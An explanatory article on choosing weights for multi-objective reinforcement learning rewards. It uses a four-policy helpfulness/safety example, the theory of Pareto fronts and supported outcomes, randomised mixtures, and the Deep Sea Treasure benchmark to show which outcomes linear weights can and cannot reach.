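# Choosing weights for a multi-objective reward function, and which outcomes the weights can reach

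## What the weights in a reward function do

A reward function is a rule that scores what an automated system does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, training changes the system's behaviour to increase its total score. Most systems have more than one aim. A chatbot should help its users but refuse to help them build a bomb, and a dam's operator wants electricity, water for irrigation and no floods. The usual approach is to score each aim separately, multiply each score by a number called its weight, and train the system on the sum. The designer, meaning the person, company or public body that sets the weights, then seems to have a separate control for each aim.

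### Objectives, policies and outcomes

An objective is a quantity that the designer wants to be large, such as helpfulness or safety. A quantity that should be small, such as cost, becomes an objective when it is given a minus sign. A policy is a rule for what the system does in every situation, and a randomised policy chooses partly by chance. Since situations vary, the theory uses expected scores, which are averages over everything that might happen. A policy's outcome is the list of its expected scores, one per objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) covers tasks that unfold over many steps, where each entry in the list is the expected sum of the rewards on one objective, usually with later rewards counting for less.

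We can rank two policies on a single objective by comparing their scores, but this often fails with several objectives because one policy may be more helpful and the other safer. The comparison is still easy when one outcome dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Nobody who cares about these objectives has a reason to pick the dominated outcome. The feasible set is the set of outcomes that the available policies can produce. A feasible outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible outcome dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes.

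Dominance narrows the choice to the policies on the front but does not rank them. To choose one, someone has to decide how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. A scalarisation is any rule that sets this trade-off by turning the list of scores into one number to maximise.

### The weighted sum and its trade-off rates

The weighted sum is the simplest scalarisation. For a policy with expected scores V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ on n objectives, it is

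w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a mine that yields several minerals. The scores are the expected kilos of each mineral, the weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the money value of everything that comes out of the ground.

Prices are a good way to think about weights in general. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8. One point of safety then adds as much to the sum as four points of helpfulness, so a policy that gives up one point of safety to gain five of helpfulness comes out ahead. This ratio is the trade-off rate: how much of one objective counts for as much as one unit of another. Nothing else about the weights matters. Weights of 2 and 8, or of 20 and 80, put all policies in the same order as 0.2 and 0.8, because multiplying every weight by the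 same positive number multiplies every policy's sum by that number too. For this reason, as Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, notes, one can always rescale the weights to add up to 1. With two objectives a single number w then fixes both weights, w and 1 − w. (What a "point" of safety amounts to depends, of course, on how the designer measures it.)

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a training method for language models that take in images as well as text. Its reward has weights of 1.0 on safety, 0.3 on a penalty for refusing harmless requests, 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.05 on efficiency, which here means asking fewer clarifying questions. The weights are meant to make safety strictly dominate, and within one conversation they do: the worst safe answer earns 0.7, while the best unsafe answer earns 0.25. But when rewards are averaged over many conversations,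 gains in helpfulness can make up for losses in safety. A rise of 0.05 in a policy's average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, exactly offsets a fall of one percentage point in its share of safe answers. A larger weight on safety would raise the gain in helpfulness needed to offset that fall, but would not rule out such trades.

Designers who choose weights set trade-off rates between outcomes, even if they never think about them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated how each would score two imaginary drives. In one, the car stays parked. In the other, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car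 that crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply. A heavy crash penalty can also teach a half-trained car never to move, but designers can address this by temporarily reducing the penalty during training, so it doesn't justify the final trade-off rate.

### An example with four policies

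In this example, a system has two objectives, helpfulness and safety, and four available policies. Helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w. The table gives each policy's scores, the formula for its weighted sum, and the value of that sum at five settings of w, with the highest sum for each w in bold.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | w = 0.2 | w = 0.38 | w = 0.39 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
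|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 2.00 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 5.00 | **8.00** |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 + 3w | 5.60 | 6.14 | **6.17** | **6.50** | 7.40 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 − w | 5.80 | 5.62 | 5.61 | 5.50 | 5.20 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w | **8.00** | **6.20** | 6.10 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal. Going down the table, each step loses helpfulness and gains safety, so no policy dominates any other.

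When w is small, safety gets most of the weight and D wins. As w grows, B overtakes D at w = 5/13 (about 0.385), where 5 + 3w = 10 − 10w, and A overtakes B at w = 5/7 (about 0.714), where 10w = 5 + 3w. So the weighted sum selects D for w below 5/13, B for w between 5/13 and 5/7, and A for w above 5/7. It never selects C, because C beats B only when w is below 1/4 and beats D only when w is above 4/9.

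The thresholds are easier to understand as trade-off rates between safety and helpfulness. Switching from D to B gains 8 points of helpfulness and loses 5 of safety, or 0.625 points of safety per point of helpfulness. Switching from B to A also loses 5 points of safety but gains only 2 of helpfulness, or 2.5 points of safety per point of helpfulness. The weights make one point of helpfulness worth w/(1 − w) points of safety. This equals 0.625 at w = 5/13 and 2.5 at w = 5/7, so each switch happens when w/(1 − w) reaches the amount of safety lost per point of helpfulness gained.

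Changing w between the thresholds does not change the outcome, so 0.4 and 0.7 both select B. Bachtler proves that, under mild conditions, the weights selecting any given outcome form a convex set, meaning that everything between two such weights selects it too. Bachtler also proves, under the same conditions, that the sets for two different outcomes meet only where the outcomes tie. With two objectives, each selectable outcome therefore has one unbroken range of w, which may be a single value.

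A weight is therefore also a poor guide to how much of each objective the agent will achieve. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a designer who wants to double a power station's output cannot simply double the reward for power. In the example, B wins at equal weights and still wins when the weight on helpfulness is twice the weight on safety (w = 2/3). Doubling that ratio to four to one (w = 0.8) raises helpfulness by a quarter, from 8 to 10, and reduces safety from 5 to zero.

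At a threshold, by contrast, a tiny change in the weight changes the outcome a lot. Between w = 0.38 and w = 0.39, the system goes from useless and perfectly safe (0, 10) to helpful and half as safe (8, 5). The winning sum only falls from 6.20 to 6.17, so a designer who watched only the total reward would miss the switch. Xu (2025) gives a general account of this for reinforcement learning in *The Policy Cliff*. The best achievable value changes smoothly with the reward, but the policy that achieves it can change abruptly when several options are tied or nearly tied. Xu extends the analysis to language models trained on several rewards at once. Adding a bonus for randomness in the system's choices removes the abrupt change, but the resulting policy is not quite the best one.

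Suppose a designer requires a safety score of at least 6 and, given that, wants as much helpfulness as possible. This is a reasonable preference, and C is the policy that meets it. But no setting of w will produce C, because C sits slightly behind the straight line from B to D. The problem is not limited to this invented set of four policies. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on how to arrange material within a structure, points out that weighted sums can miss whole portions of a Pareto front.

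### Why designers use one number at all

People add the objectives up largely because the standard tools require it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of a single reward, and most of its algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks the value of a situation into the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. This breakdown works only if the total is a sum of those parts.

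With a weighted sum, weighting the totals gives the same number as weighting the rewards at each step and adding them up. As Roijers and colleagues show, the designer can therefore apply the weights step by step and use any standard algorithm on the result. This is generally not true of other scalarisations. For example, if the rule is to take the lower of two scores, and a system earns (0, 3) in its first step and (3, 0) in its second, the totals are (3, 3) and the rule gives 3. Applying the rule at each step and adding the results gives 0.

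*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that, for linear rules, scoring a policy's average result gives the same number as scoring each run separately and averaging the scores. A policy that scores 5 on safety every time therefore looks the same to a weighted sum as one that alternates between 10 and 0, whatever the weights, because both have the same expected safety.

According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), linear weights are ubiquitous in the field, despite their known limitations, because they allow simple algorithms and are easy to interpret.

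Some researchers have also defended the single number on principle. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. In "Reward is Enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton add that such a signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept this but reply that a linear weighting restricts which solutions the system can find. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) supports the critics further by reporting a proof by Miura that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than a single one can. The critics seem clearly right about linear weightings, since a designer who wants C has a coherent preference that no weighted combination of the helpfulness and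 safety scores expresses. Whether a single reward constructed some other way could always express what the designer wants is a harder question, but designers who simply add up their objectives are not relying on the answer.

### Weights set before and after seeing the options

How much a designer controls through the weights depends on what the designer knows when setting them. A designer who has seen the table above and prefers B can get it with any w from 0.39 to 0.71, but the weight then only implements a choice already made on other grounds. Without the table, a designer can only choose the rate at which to trade one objective for another and find out afterwards which outcome it produces.

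Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. In their example, a train line would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. A planner may be unable to say how many minutes of travel time the view is worth, but still know which plan to build after seeing the finished plans. In such cases, they advise computing a set of policies first and letting people choose from it.

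Engineers commonly guess some weights, train the system, look at its behaviour, and adjust the weights until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind, because the engineer sees only the outcomes of the few weightings tried, and a much better one may lie among the rest. They also object that a government should decide how to balance floods against irrigation, but this process leaves the engineer to guess the government's preferences. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, favour systems that learn many policies and leave the choice among them until later. This takes more resources, however, and they report other researchers' view that learning the whole set may be impractical for very large models.

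Even a designer who has seen every option may not get the policy with the highest weighted sum, because training may not find it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that trained language models to produce process models, which are formal descriptions of how a piece of work proceeds. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), putting extra weight on one kind of quality did not improve it. With the larger Qwen2.5, every weighted reward shifted the model towards the same kind of quality at the expense of another, regardless of which one the weights favoured.

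Free choice of the weights does not give a designer free choice of the outcome. In the four-policy example, a designer who can use any w, knows all the scores and has a perfect training method can obtain only three of the four Pareto-optimal outcomes. The designer has less control if any of these conditions fails. Letting the system choose between policies by chance changes the feasible set.

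## Which outcomes a weighted sum can reach

Suppose the system in the four-policy example picks a policy at random at the start of each conversation, choosing B with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8. Its expected helpfulness is then 5 and its expected safety 6.875. This mixture is as helpful as C and safer, so C is no longer Pareto-optimal once randomised policies are available. Other probabilities give the other points on the line segment between B and D, and any other pair of policies can be mixed in the same way.

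A set of outcomes is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary. Randomising over a finite list of policies makes the feasible set both convex and closed. Without randomisation, the set can have dents, and there may be no weights that give a Pareto-optimal outcome in a dent, such as C, the highest weighted sum. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s almost exactly which outcomes weights can select from a closed convex set, and the exceptions all involve weights of zero.

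### From weights to outcomes and back

If every weight is positive, any outcome with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Suppose a feasible outcome V′ dominated such an outcome V. V′ would then score at least as high as V on every objective and higher on at least one. Because every weight is positive, V′ would have a higher weighted sum than V, which contradicts the choice of V. The proof doesn't use convexity, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that it works for any class of policies.

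If any weight is zero, the last step fails, and V is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no feasible outcome beats it on every objective at once. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five actions and two objectives, in which one action scores (0.8, 0.7) and another scores (0.8, 0.2). If all the weight is on the first objective, these two actions tie for the highest sum, although the one scoring (0.8, 0.7) dominates the other.

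Conversely, if the feasible set is convex, every Pareto-optimal outcome wins under some weights. With two objectives, we can see this on a chart with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Let V be a Pareto-optimal outcome. No feasible outcome lies in the region of points that are both more helpful and safer than V. This region and the feasible set are both convex and do not overlap, so some straight line separates them (a plane with three objectives, a hyperplane with more). The line must pass through V, since V belongs to the feasible set and sits at the corner of the region. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region, so it slopes downwards or is exactly horizontal or vertical.

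All points on such a line have the same weighted sum, for some nonnegative weights. The line's steepness is the trade-off rate. Every feasible outcome lies on the line or on its lower side, so none has a higher sum than V. Mathematicians say that the line supports the feasible set at V, and a Pareto-optimal outcome is supported if it has such a line. C had no such line before randomisation, because it lies below the line from B to D.

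### What happens when a weight is zero

So positive weights always give Pareto-optimal outcomes, and every Pareto-optimal outcome of a convex set wins under some non-negative weights. It would be convenient if one of these statements also held in reverse, but neither does. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, show this with a small economy. (They are economists, so their objectives are people's utilities and their weighted sum is a measure of social welfare, but the mathematics is the same.)

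Suppose Ann and Ben share one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine. Ann's utility is the amount of bread she gets. Ben's utility is the square root of his bread plus the amount of his wine. If all the weight is on Ann's utility, any plan that gives her the whole loaf maximises the weighted sum, however they split the wine. Ben's utility can then be anything from 0 to 1, so on a chart these outcomes form a vertical segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Only the top one is Pareto-optimal, because in all the others Ann has wine that would raise Ben's utility without lowering hers.

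The other reversal fails at (1, 1), the top of the segment, which is Pareto-optimal although no positive weights select it. In the plan that gives this outcome, Ann has all the bread and Ben all the wine. If a ten-thousandth of the loaf moves to Ben, Ann loses 0.0001 and Ben gains 0.01, a hundred times as much. The ratio of his gain to her loss grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks. For any positive weight on Ben, moving a small enough amount of bread to him therefore increases the weighted sum, so (1, 1) does not maximize it.

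The unlimited ratio causes the trouble. Optimisation theorists call a Pareto-optimal outcome properly efficient if the trade-off rates between objectives stay bounded around it. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) gives the standard theorem that, in convex problems, the properly efficient outcomes are exactly those that maximise the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights.

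### Limits, and rounds of maximisation

Positive weights can get arbitrarily close to (1, 1). If Ben's weight is 1/n of Ann's, the best plan gives Ben 1/(4n²) of the loaf. For n = 10 the outcome is (0.9975, 1.05), and for n = 100 it is (0.999975, 1.005). Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal outcome in a closed convex set is a limit of outcomes that maximize a weighted sum with positive weights. *Topological properties of the efficient point set* (Peleg, 1972) gave a new proof and used the theorem to show that the Pareto front of such a set is contractible. This means that the front is in one piece and can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself.

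Che and colleagues put these facts into a chain, in which each set contains the one before it:

1. outcomes that win under some strictly positive weights;
2. Pareto-optimal outcomes;
3. outcomes in the first set, together with all their limits;
4. outcomes that win under some non-negative weights, not all zero.

With two objectives, the second and third sets are the same, so "Pareto-optimal" just means "a limit of positive-weight winners". Suppose a sequence of such winners approached an outcome that another outcome V dominated. The limit wins under the limiting weights, and a dominated outcome cannot win if both weights are positive, so one weight must be zero, say the weight on safety. The limit then has the highest feasible helpfulness, and V is equally helpful and safer. But every winner in the sequence is Pareto-optimal and no more helpful than V, so each must be at least as safe as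 V. Their safety scores therefore cannot approach the limit's lower score, which means the limit cannot be dominated.

The hope fails with three objectives. Che and colleagues use a shape that goes back to the 1953 paper. In one version, the objectives are helpfulness, safety and speed, and the feasible outcomes are all the mixtures of the outcome V = (0, 1, 1) with points on a circular arc from K = (0, 1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The arc point (0.28, 0.96, 0) wins under the weights 0.28, 0.96 and 0.03, with a sum of 1 against 0.99 for V. Points on the arc closer to K also win under positive weights if the weight on speed is small enough. These winners approach K, although V is as helpful and as safe as K, and faster. In the limit the weight on speed is zero, so K and V have the same weighted sum.

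Describing the Pareto-optimal outcomes exactly takes more than one maximisation. Che and colleagues proved that an outcome of a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it remains after some series of rounds. Each round has its own non-negative weights and keeps only the outcomes with the highest weighted sum among those left from the round before. In the last round, every weight is positive. For Ann and Ben, two rounds are enough. The first puts all the weight on Ann and leaves the vertical segment, and the second gives both positive weight and leaves (1, 1).

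The first half of the proof shows that no survivor is dominated. An outcome that dominated a survivor would score at least as well in every round, so it would reach the last round and beat the survivor there. The second half shows that suitable weights always exist and that the number of rounds needed never exceeds the number of objectives, because the set of remaining outcomes loses at least one dimension each round.

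The published version, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), proves that the rounds amount to a single weighted sum in which some weights are infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If Ben's weight is infinitesimal and Ann's is ordinary, Ben still counts, but no gain for him can make up for any loss to her. Such a ranking is not continuous. With ordinary positive weights, an outcome ranked strictly above another stays above it after a small enough change in the scores. With infinitesimal weights, an arbitrarily small change can reverse the order. For example, a gain of 1 for Ben decides the ranking when Ann's scores are equal, but a loss to Ann of one part in a billion reverses it. A designer who thinks that safety should come before everything else has preferences of this kind, which ordinary weights can only approximate.

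None of this is needed when the feasible set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. A polytope has only finitely many slopes, so trade-off rates can't grow without limit as they did for Ann and Ben. Che and colleagues and Grand-Clément both prove that every Pareto-optimal outcome of a polytope maximizes the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights.

### Computing the weights for a target

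A designer can also use the supporting line to find the weights for a wanted outcome. Suppose h and s are the scores for helpfulness and safety, and the feasible outcomes form a quarter disc where both scores are at least zero and h² + s² is at most 100. The front is the arc h² + s² = 100, and the designer wants the outcome (6, 8).

The line that touches a circle at a point is perpendicular to the radius there. The weights are perpendicular to the same line, so they must be in the same proportion as the scores:

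w / (1 − w) = h / s, and therefore w = h / (h + s).

For (6, 8), this gives w = 6/14, or about 0.43. The weighted sum is then 7.14 at the target, compared with 7.09 at (5, 8.66) and 7.08 at (7, 7.14). With these weights, one point of helpfulness is worth 6/8, or 0.75, points of safety, which is the same rate at which the designer can trade one for the other along the front at (6, 8).

A designer can choose any outcome on this front by choosing w. But the formula depends on the front's shape, so the same weight can select a different outcome on another front. In the four-policy example, w = 6/14 selects B, at (8, 5). The formula also works only for targets on the front. A designer who wanted (8, 8) and used the formula would set w = 0.5 and get (7.07, 7.07), because (8, 8) isn't feasible.

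A designer who doesn't know the front can often find enough of it with a few well-chosen weights. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) describes a method that takes two known outcomes, solves linear equations for the weights at which they tie, and optimises with those weights. In the four-policy example, the designer might start with A and D, the best policies for each objective alone. They tie at w = 1/2, and optimising there finds B. D and B tie at w = 5/13, B and A tie at w = 5/7, and no policy does better than the tied pair at either weight. After these three further optimisations, the designer knows that A, B and D are the only corners of the front.

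Knowing the front also helps a designer who wants a range of outcomes to choose from. On the quarter circle, a small step in w moves the outcome twice as far along the arc near w = 0.5 as it does near w = 0 or w = 1, so evenly spaced weights leave the middle of the arc thinly covered. *SURFACE* (2026) derives the general correction: to spread outcomes evenly over a front, one should sample weights in proportion to how much of the front each small region of weights covers. (If some outcomes matter more than others, one multiplies by their importance.)

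### Sequential decisions and the polytope of outcomes

Most systems trained with reinforcement learning make many decisions in a row. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state, picks an action, and moves to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state.

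Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that the feasible set is a polytope when each objective is a long-run average cost. (Lower costs are better, which flips the orientation but changes nothing else.) They describe a policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. These shares can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible lists of shares form a polytope. The average cost on each objective is a weighted total of the shares, so the achievable combinations of average costs also form a polytope. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and an environment that does not split into separate parts where the system could get stuck permanently.

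The corners of the polytope of shares are the deterministic policies, and two neighbouring corners differ in what the system does in exactly one state. To get an outcome on the edge between them, the system only has to randomise in that state. The right probability depends on how much time each policy spends there. If the first policy spends 20% of its time in that state and the second spends 40%, the system gets an outcome exactly halfway between theirs by taking the first policy's action there with probability 1/3, not 1/2. Luo and Pappas apply this to the problem of when a battery-powered sensor should transmit its readings, where each corner of the front is a threshold rule for transmitting.

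The feasible set has the same shape under other common ways of adding up rewards. Grand-Clément proves this for totals in which later rewards count for less, and Qiu and colleagues prove it for tasks of fixed length. Both proofs assume that all the objectives are scored in the same environment. Grand-Clément also shows that the set is still convex when the objectives are scores under different models of how the environment behaves, but a policy may then need to remember the past to reach some outcomes in the set. Maximising even an equally weighted sum of two such scores is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

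The outcome of a deterministic policy is not always a corner of the feasible set. The four-policy example is a decision process with one state and four actions. With randomisation, its feasible set is the triangle with corners A, B and D, and C lies inside it. The front consists of the edges from D to B and from B to A.

### Ties on edges and faces

Every point on those two edges is supported, so in the sense of the theorems weights can reach all of them. The designer who required a safety score of at least 6, and therefore wanted C, should now aim for (6.4, 6). The system gets there by following B with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2. The supporting line at that point runs along the edge, and the weight that goes with it is w = 5/13. But at w = 5/13 every other point on the edge has the same weighted sum, 80/13, including D, with no helpfulness, and B, with a safety score of only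 5. Training could return any of them. With w slightly smaller the answer is D, and with w slightly larger it is B. (Even the exact weight is awkward to enter into a computer, since neither a decimal nor a binary fraction with finitely many digits equals 5/13.)

A plot of the best achievable sum against w also shows this. Each policy's sum is a straight line, and the best sum follows the lines for D, B and A in turn, with kinks at 5/13 and 5/7. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best sum is always convex and piecewise linear in the kind of decision process it studies. The sum for a mixture of B and D is also a straight line, which passes through the kink at 5/13 and lies below the best sum everywhere else. So no value of w makes the mixture better than both B and D.

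The extreme case is a front that is one straight line. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example in which all outcomes on the front tie at equal weights and any other weights select an endpoint. Qiu and colleagues use a similar example, with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) and all the mixtures between them. They argue that weights cover every Pareto-optimal policy here but give little control, because a whole line of different outcomes shares one weighting. That seems right, so although linear weights can find the whole front when policies are randomised, the designer can't necessarily use them to pick a point on it.

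Extra rounds of weighted maximisation can't single out (6.4, 6). Along an edge, any further weighted sum either increases towards one endpoint, so maximising it picks that endpoint, or stays constant, which leaves the whole edge tied. To get (6.4, 6), the designer has to specify the mixture directly or use something other than a weighted sum.

Ties also limit what a designer can learn about the front by trying weights. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of making two corners tie, so the search returns only corners. This is a small problem with two objectives, since the designer can join neighbouring corners with straight lines. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that with three objectives, one must also work out which corners share a face, which takes considerable effort. Their method uses weights only once, to find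 a first corner. It then tries the deterministic policies that differ from that corner's policy in a single state, works out which faces they form with the corner, keeps the Pareto-optimal faces, and repeats this at each new corner.

The ties matter more when the edges are longer. A process with 20 states and three actions per state has 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion. If many of these are corners of the front, the edges may be so short that the front is practically a smooth curve, and the designer has nearly the same control as on the quarter circle. But a large number of policies does not guarantee short edges, since most of the policies may lie inside the polytope, as C does.

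Grand-Clément raises another objection to mixtures, which applies even when a designer can specify them. Randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to justify in fields such as medicine, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A designer who rules out randomisation for such reasons also loses the convexity that the theorems depend on.

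### What the designer can fix

If training finds a policy with the highest weighted sum, weights guarantee an outcome when they give it a higher sum than every other outcome. Every point on the quarter circle's front has such weights, but on a polytope only the front's corners do. In the four-policy example, those corners are A, B and D.

To find the right weights for such an outcome, the designer needs to know that it is on the front and what the front's slope is there. This is enough in a convex set because if no nearby outcome lies beyond the line with that slope, no outcome in the set does. How accurately the designer must know the slope depends on the front's shape. B wins at any trade-off rate between 0.625 and 2.5 points of safety per point of helpfulness, so a rough guess is enough. On the quarter circle, the curvature allows fine control, but it also means that any error in the weight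 changes the outcome. For example, a designer who aims for (6, 8) but sets w to 0.48 instead of 0.43 gets (6.78, 7.35).

Some outcomes can be reached only with a weight of zero. The ends of the quarter circle, (10, 0) and (0, 10), maximize the weighted sum only when the other objective has zero weight. The zero weight is harmless in this example because only one feasible outcome has a helpfulness of 10. In general, a designer who sets a weight to zero should check for ties and break them by maximizing a second weighted sum, with every weight positive, among the tied outcomes. Using a tiny positive weight instead of zero is simpler and guarantees a Pareto-optimal outcome, though it may differ slightly from the intended one.

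A negative weight on safety rewards the system for being unsafe. A penalty on cost doesn't count as a negative weight, because it is a positive weight on minus cost. In the example from Qiu and colleagues with the scores (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), weights of 1 and −0.1 give sums of 0.73 and 0.78, so the dominated action beats the one that dominates it. Designers can end up with negative weights by accident. One common way to find a compromise is to draw a plane through the best outcomes for each objective alone and find the feasible outcome farthest beyond it. The weights for that outcome are the components of the direction perpendicular to the plane, and *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) notes that they are sure to be non-negative only if those components all have the same sign. If the set of outcomes is closed and convex,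 allowing negative weights gains the designer nothing, since every Pareto-optimal outcome already has non-negative weights that support it.

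## Pareto-optimal outcomes that no weights select

When a system may not choose at random, some Pareto-optimal outcomes, such as C in the four-policy example, are unsupported, meaning that no weights select them. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, described the problem as already well known and gave a geometrical argument for it. Bouyssou calls it a "folk remark" of multi-criteria decision making. Designers can still easily overlook it, because trying different weights shows them only the outcomes that some weights select.

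### Why weights miss a dent

With the weights fixed, a higher weighted sum moves the line of equal sums outwards, away from the origin, without changing its slope. The winning outcome is therefore the last feasible point that the line touches. (*Optimization Toolbox* (2005), a software manual, explains the method in this way for costs, where the line stops at the first feasible point instead.)

In the four-policy example, C is at (5, 6), below the straight line from B to D, which passes through (5, 6.875). Any downward-sloping line through C has at least one of B and D on its outer side, so the moving line reaches C before it reaches at least one of them.

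The point (5, 6.875) is a mixture of B and D, so its weighted sum is an average of theirs. If safety has any weight, this average is higher than C's sum. At least one of B and D must score as high as their average, so it beats C too. If safety has no weight, A wins. The argument doesn't require the system to be able to use the mixture, so C loses even when random choice is forbidden.

Whether an outcome is supported is a poor measure of how good it is. No weights would select C even if its safety score were 6.8. At 6.9, C would have the highest weighted score, but only for w between about 0.383 and 0.388.

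A smooth front can have the same problem. Suppose the front runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10) along a circle centred on (10, 10), so that it curves towards the origin, and the designer wants the outcome (2, 4). The slope of the front at (2, 4) gives w = 4/7, which would be the right weight if the front bulged outwards. Here, the weighted sum with w = 4/7 is 2.86 at (2, 4), compared with 4.29 at (0, 10) and 5.71 at (10, 0). No point on the front has a lower sum than (2, 4) at these weights, so training that improved the sum in small steps would move away from it, one way or the other along the front. Every other choice of w also selects one of the two ends.

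### When chance is not acceptable

Since a mixture beats C wherever chance is allowed, how much the missed outcomes matter depends on how often randomising is unacceptable.

One-off decisions are the clearest case. Suppose a hospital will install one system and keep it for ten years, and the scores in the example are certain rather than averages. If the hospital draws lots between B and D, it gets one of the two, never the scores (5, 6.875). If it needs a safety score of at least 6, B fails the requirement and D is not helpful at all. C meets the requirement and is half as helpful as the most helpful policy.

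Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that under rules other than the weighted sum, scoring each run can give a different result from scoring the average outcome. Suppose the score equals helpfulness if safety is at least 6, and zero otherwise. C scores 5 either way. The mixture of B and D with an average outcome of (6.4, 6) scores 6.4 if the rule applies to the average, but zero if it applies to each run, because B isn't safe enough and D has zero helpfulness. So a designer should prefer C if every run matters, and the mixture if only the total over many conversations matters.

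Even with a million conversations, some people may object that a lottery treats like cases differently. Whether it does depends on the definition. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions such as sorting drivers into high-risk and low-risk classes for car insurance. Under one of its definitions, a policy's actions are fair if people with the same relevant characteristics have the same probability of each decision, whatever group they belong to. A lottery meets this definition. But two drivers with identical records could then pay different premiums because of a random number, and it is hard to see how the insurer would justify this to the one who pays more. If treating like cases alike means giving them the same decision, the lottery fails and dents matter again.

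Linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies even when policies can choose actions at random. Bian and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the class of policies is not convex, as is typical of many policy parameterizations. For example, a neural network that outputs action probabilities may be unable to reproduce a random choice between two other networks of the same size.

### Deep Sea Treasure

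The best-known test problem with a dented Pareto front is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine explores a grid containing ten treasures. They are worth between 1 and 124, and the deeper ones are worth more. Each step takes one unit of time, and the two objectives are to maximize treasure and minimize time. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes the front as ten points that form a concave curve, which here means that it sags inwards.

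*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) notes that only two of the ten policies are optimal for some choice of linear weights. One takes the nearest treasure, worth 1 and one step away, and the other takes the deepest, worth 124 and 19 steps away. The treasure worth 24 takes 13 steps. A submarine that went for the deepest treasure with probability 0.19 and otherwise took the nearest would, on average, collect about 24 in 4.4 steps. The treasure worth 24 therefore loses to one of the two extremes at any weights, just as C loses to B or D.

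Experiments agree with the geometry. In *gTLO* (2022), a linear learner converged to the two extremes, while a learner that used thresholds found the whole front in nearly all of its ten runs. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three learners:

- The linear learner maximised the weighted sum.
- The Chebyshev learner minimised the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome, a rule that can select outcomes in a dent.
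- Pareto Q-learning used no weights and learned a whole set of undominated outcomes in a single run.

They trained the first two for 400,000 steps at each of 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, and averaged all results over ten random seeds. The table also gives the hypervolume, the area of the region that the discovered outcomes dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome.

| Learner | Outcomes found | Hypervolume |
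|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Full list of outcomes | 10 | 801.84 |

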